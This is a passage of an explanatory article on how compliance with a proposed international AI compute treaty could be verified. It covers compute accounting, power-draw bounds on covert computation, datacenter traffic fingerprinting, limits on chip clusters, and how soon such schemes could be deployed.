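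This inspection never requires B to work out a model's history from its final weights. Both countries hold fingerprints of the traffic made at the time, so A can't falsify the record afterwards. To check training in the same way, both computers would replay a segment of the run. The traffic between chips during training is too heavy to tap cheaply, so the taps would mainly cover what enters and leaves the group of chips, and the replay would have to account for what happened inside.

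Random checks can be enough because a country that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid being caught even once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is 20 times what a country hoped to gain, a detection chance above 5% should deter it. This works only if other countries would impose such a penalty.

### Accounting for undeclared work

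Even a perfect check of a declared run can't show that there was no other run. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem with two parts: accounting for the chips in known datacenters, and making sure there are no hidden ones. In the simplest form of compute accounting, an operator adds up the work inspectors have confirmed and shows that too little chip time remains for a violation.

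For example, a datacenter with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors confirm how the operator used 6.5 million of them, or about 90%. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the remaining 700,000 chip-hours could supply up to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a forbidden run within the month, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the chip-hours, assuming the chips can run at full speed.

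Compute totals are also uncertain when the operator is honest, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might use this difference to hide extra computation. They suggest avoiding some of the accounting by arranging chips in groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could then answer text requests but couldn't easily train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this arrangement with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. However, better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective, and the limits might also interfere with image and video requests.

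Every operation uses energy, but power readings alone are weak evidence of the total work a machine has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well power readings measure total work when the operator is trying to deceive the inspectors. They calculated an upper bound on the hidden work that the readings could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the bound was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in some number formats than in others. Real hardware might not reach this bound, but in a case they tested, the hidden work came to at least 0.41 of capacity.

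The bound fell to 0.059 when Kimpson and colleagues added the strictest restrictions, including letting inspectors rerun the declared work under observed conditions. This is a large improvement, but if the same fraction applied to the 10,000 H100s above, up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month could still go unnoticed. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, so inspectors would need to rerun declared work as well as measure power.

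Another approach is to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the datacenter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that fingerprints all traffic in and out of a datacenter and removes places where an operator could hide messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) describes a system that measures how well permitted computation predicts the datacenter's outputs. The better the predictions, the less room there is to smuggle out anything else. A country could still train a forbidden model inside, but it would struggle to get the model out and use it elsewhere. Both systems need guards and inspections to prevent people from carrying data out on hard drives.

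None of this helps with datacenters that inspectors don't know about. For those, the treaty would depend on tracking chips and on intelligence gathering. Outside monitored sites, the draft treaty would ban any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Someone who linked many such groups together could reach that total much faster.

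### How soon could it work?

The more optimistic researchers think compliance with a treaty could be verified within a few years. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules about the work done in datacenters but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable even if countries needed them very soon, because physical access can make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could read an operator's code today with the operator's permission, although few governments would welcome that. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but they expect advances in AI to make it less effective.

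Cankaya wants a system that countries could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of the device that fingerprints a datacenter's traffic would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

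Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more sceptical. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. For counters built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development, followed by another 4 years before enough chips have them. Governments could conveniently introduce controls through the few companies that now make nearly all advanced chips, but production may not stay this concentrated long enough for the work to be completed.

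The optimists and Ansari are partly talking about different devices. Taps and inspections can be added to existing datacenters without the long wait for new chips, but they still need testing against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, yet they expect operators could bypass the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A plan to install taps and inspections within months is therefore much less certain than one that allows several years.

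No government appears to have adopted such a scheme. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) described the benefits that an internationally accepted technical approach could bring, but treated that approach as still to be built. In April 2026, Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers to report their own computation, with no independent technical check. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, while the UK's evaluations are voluntary. A new US administration revoked the American reporting order in January 2025. International proposals were at most in early negotiation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist.
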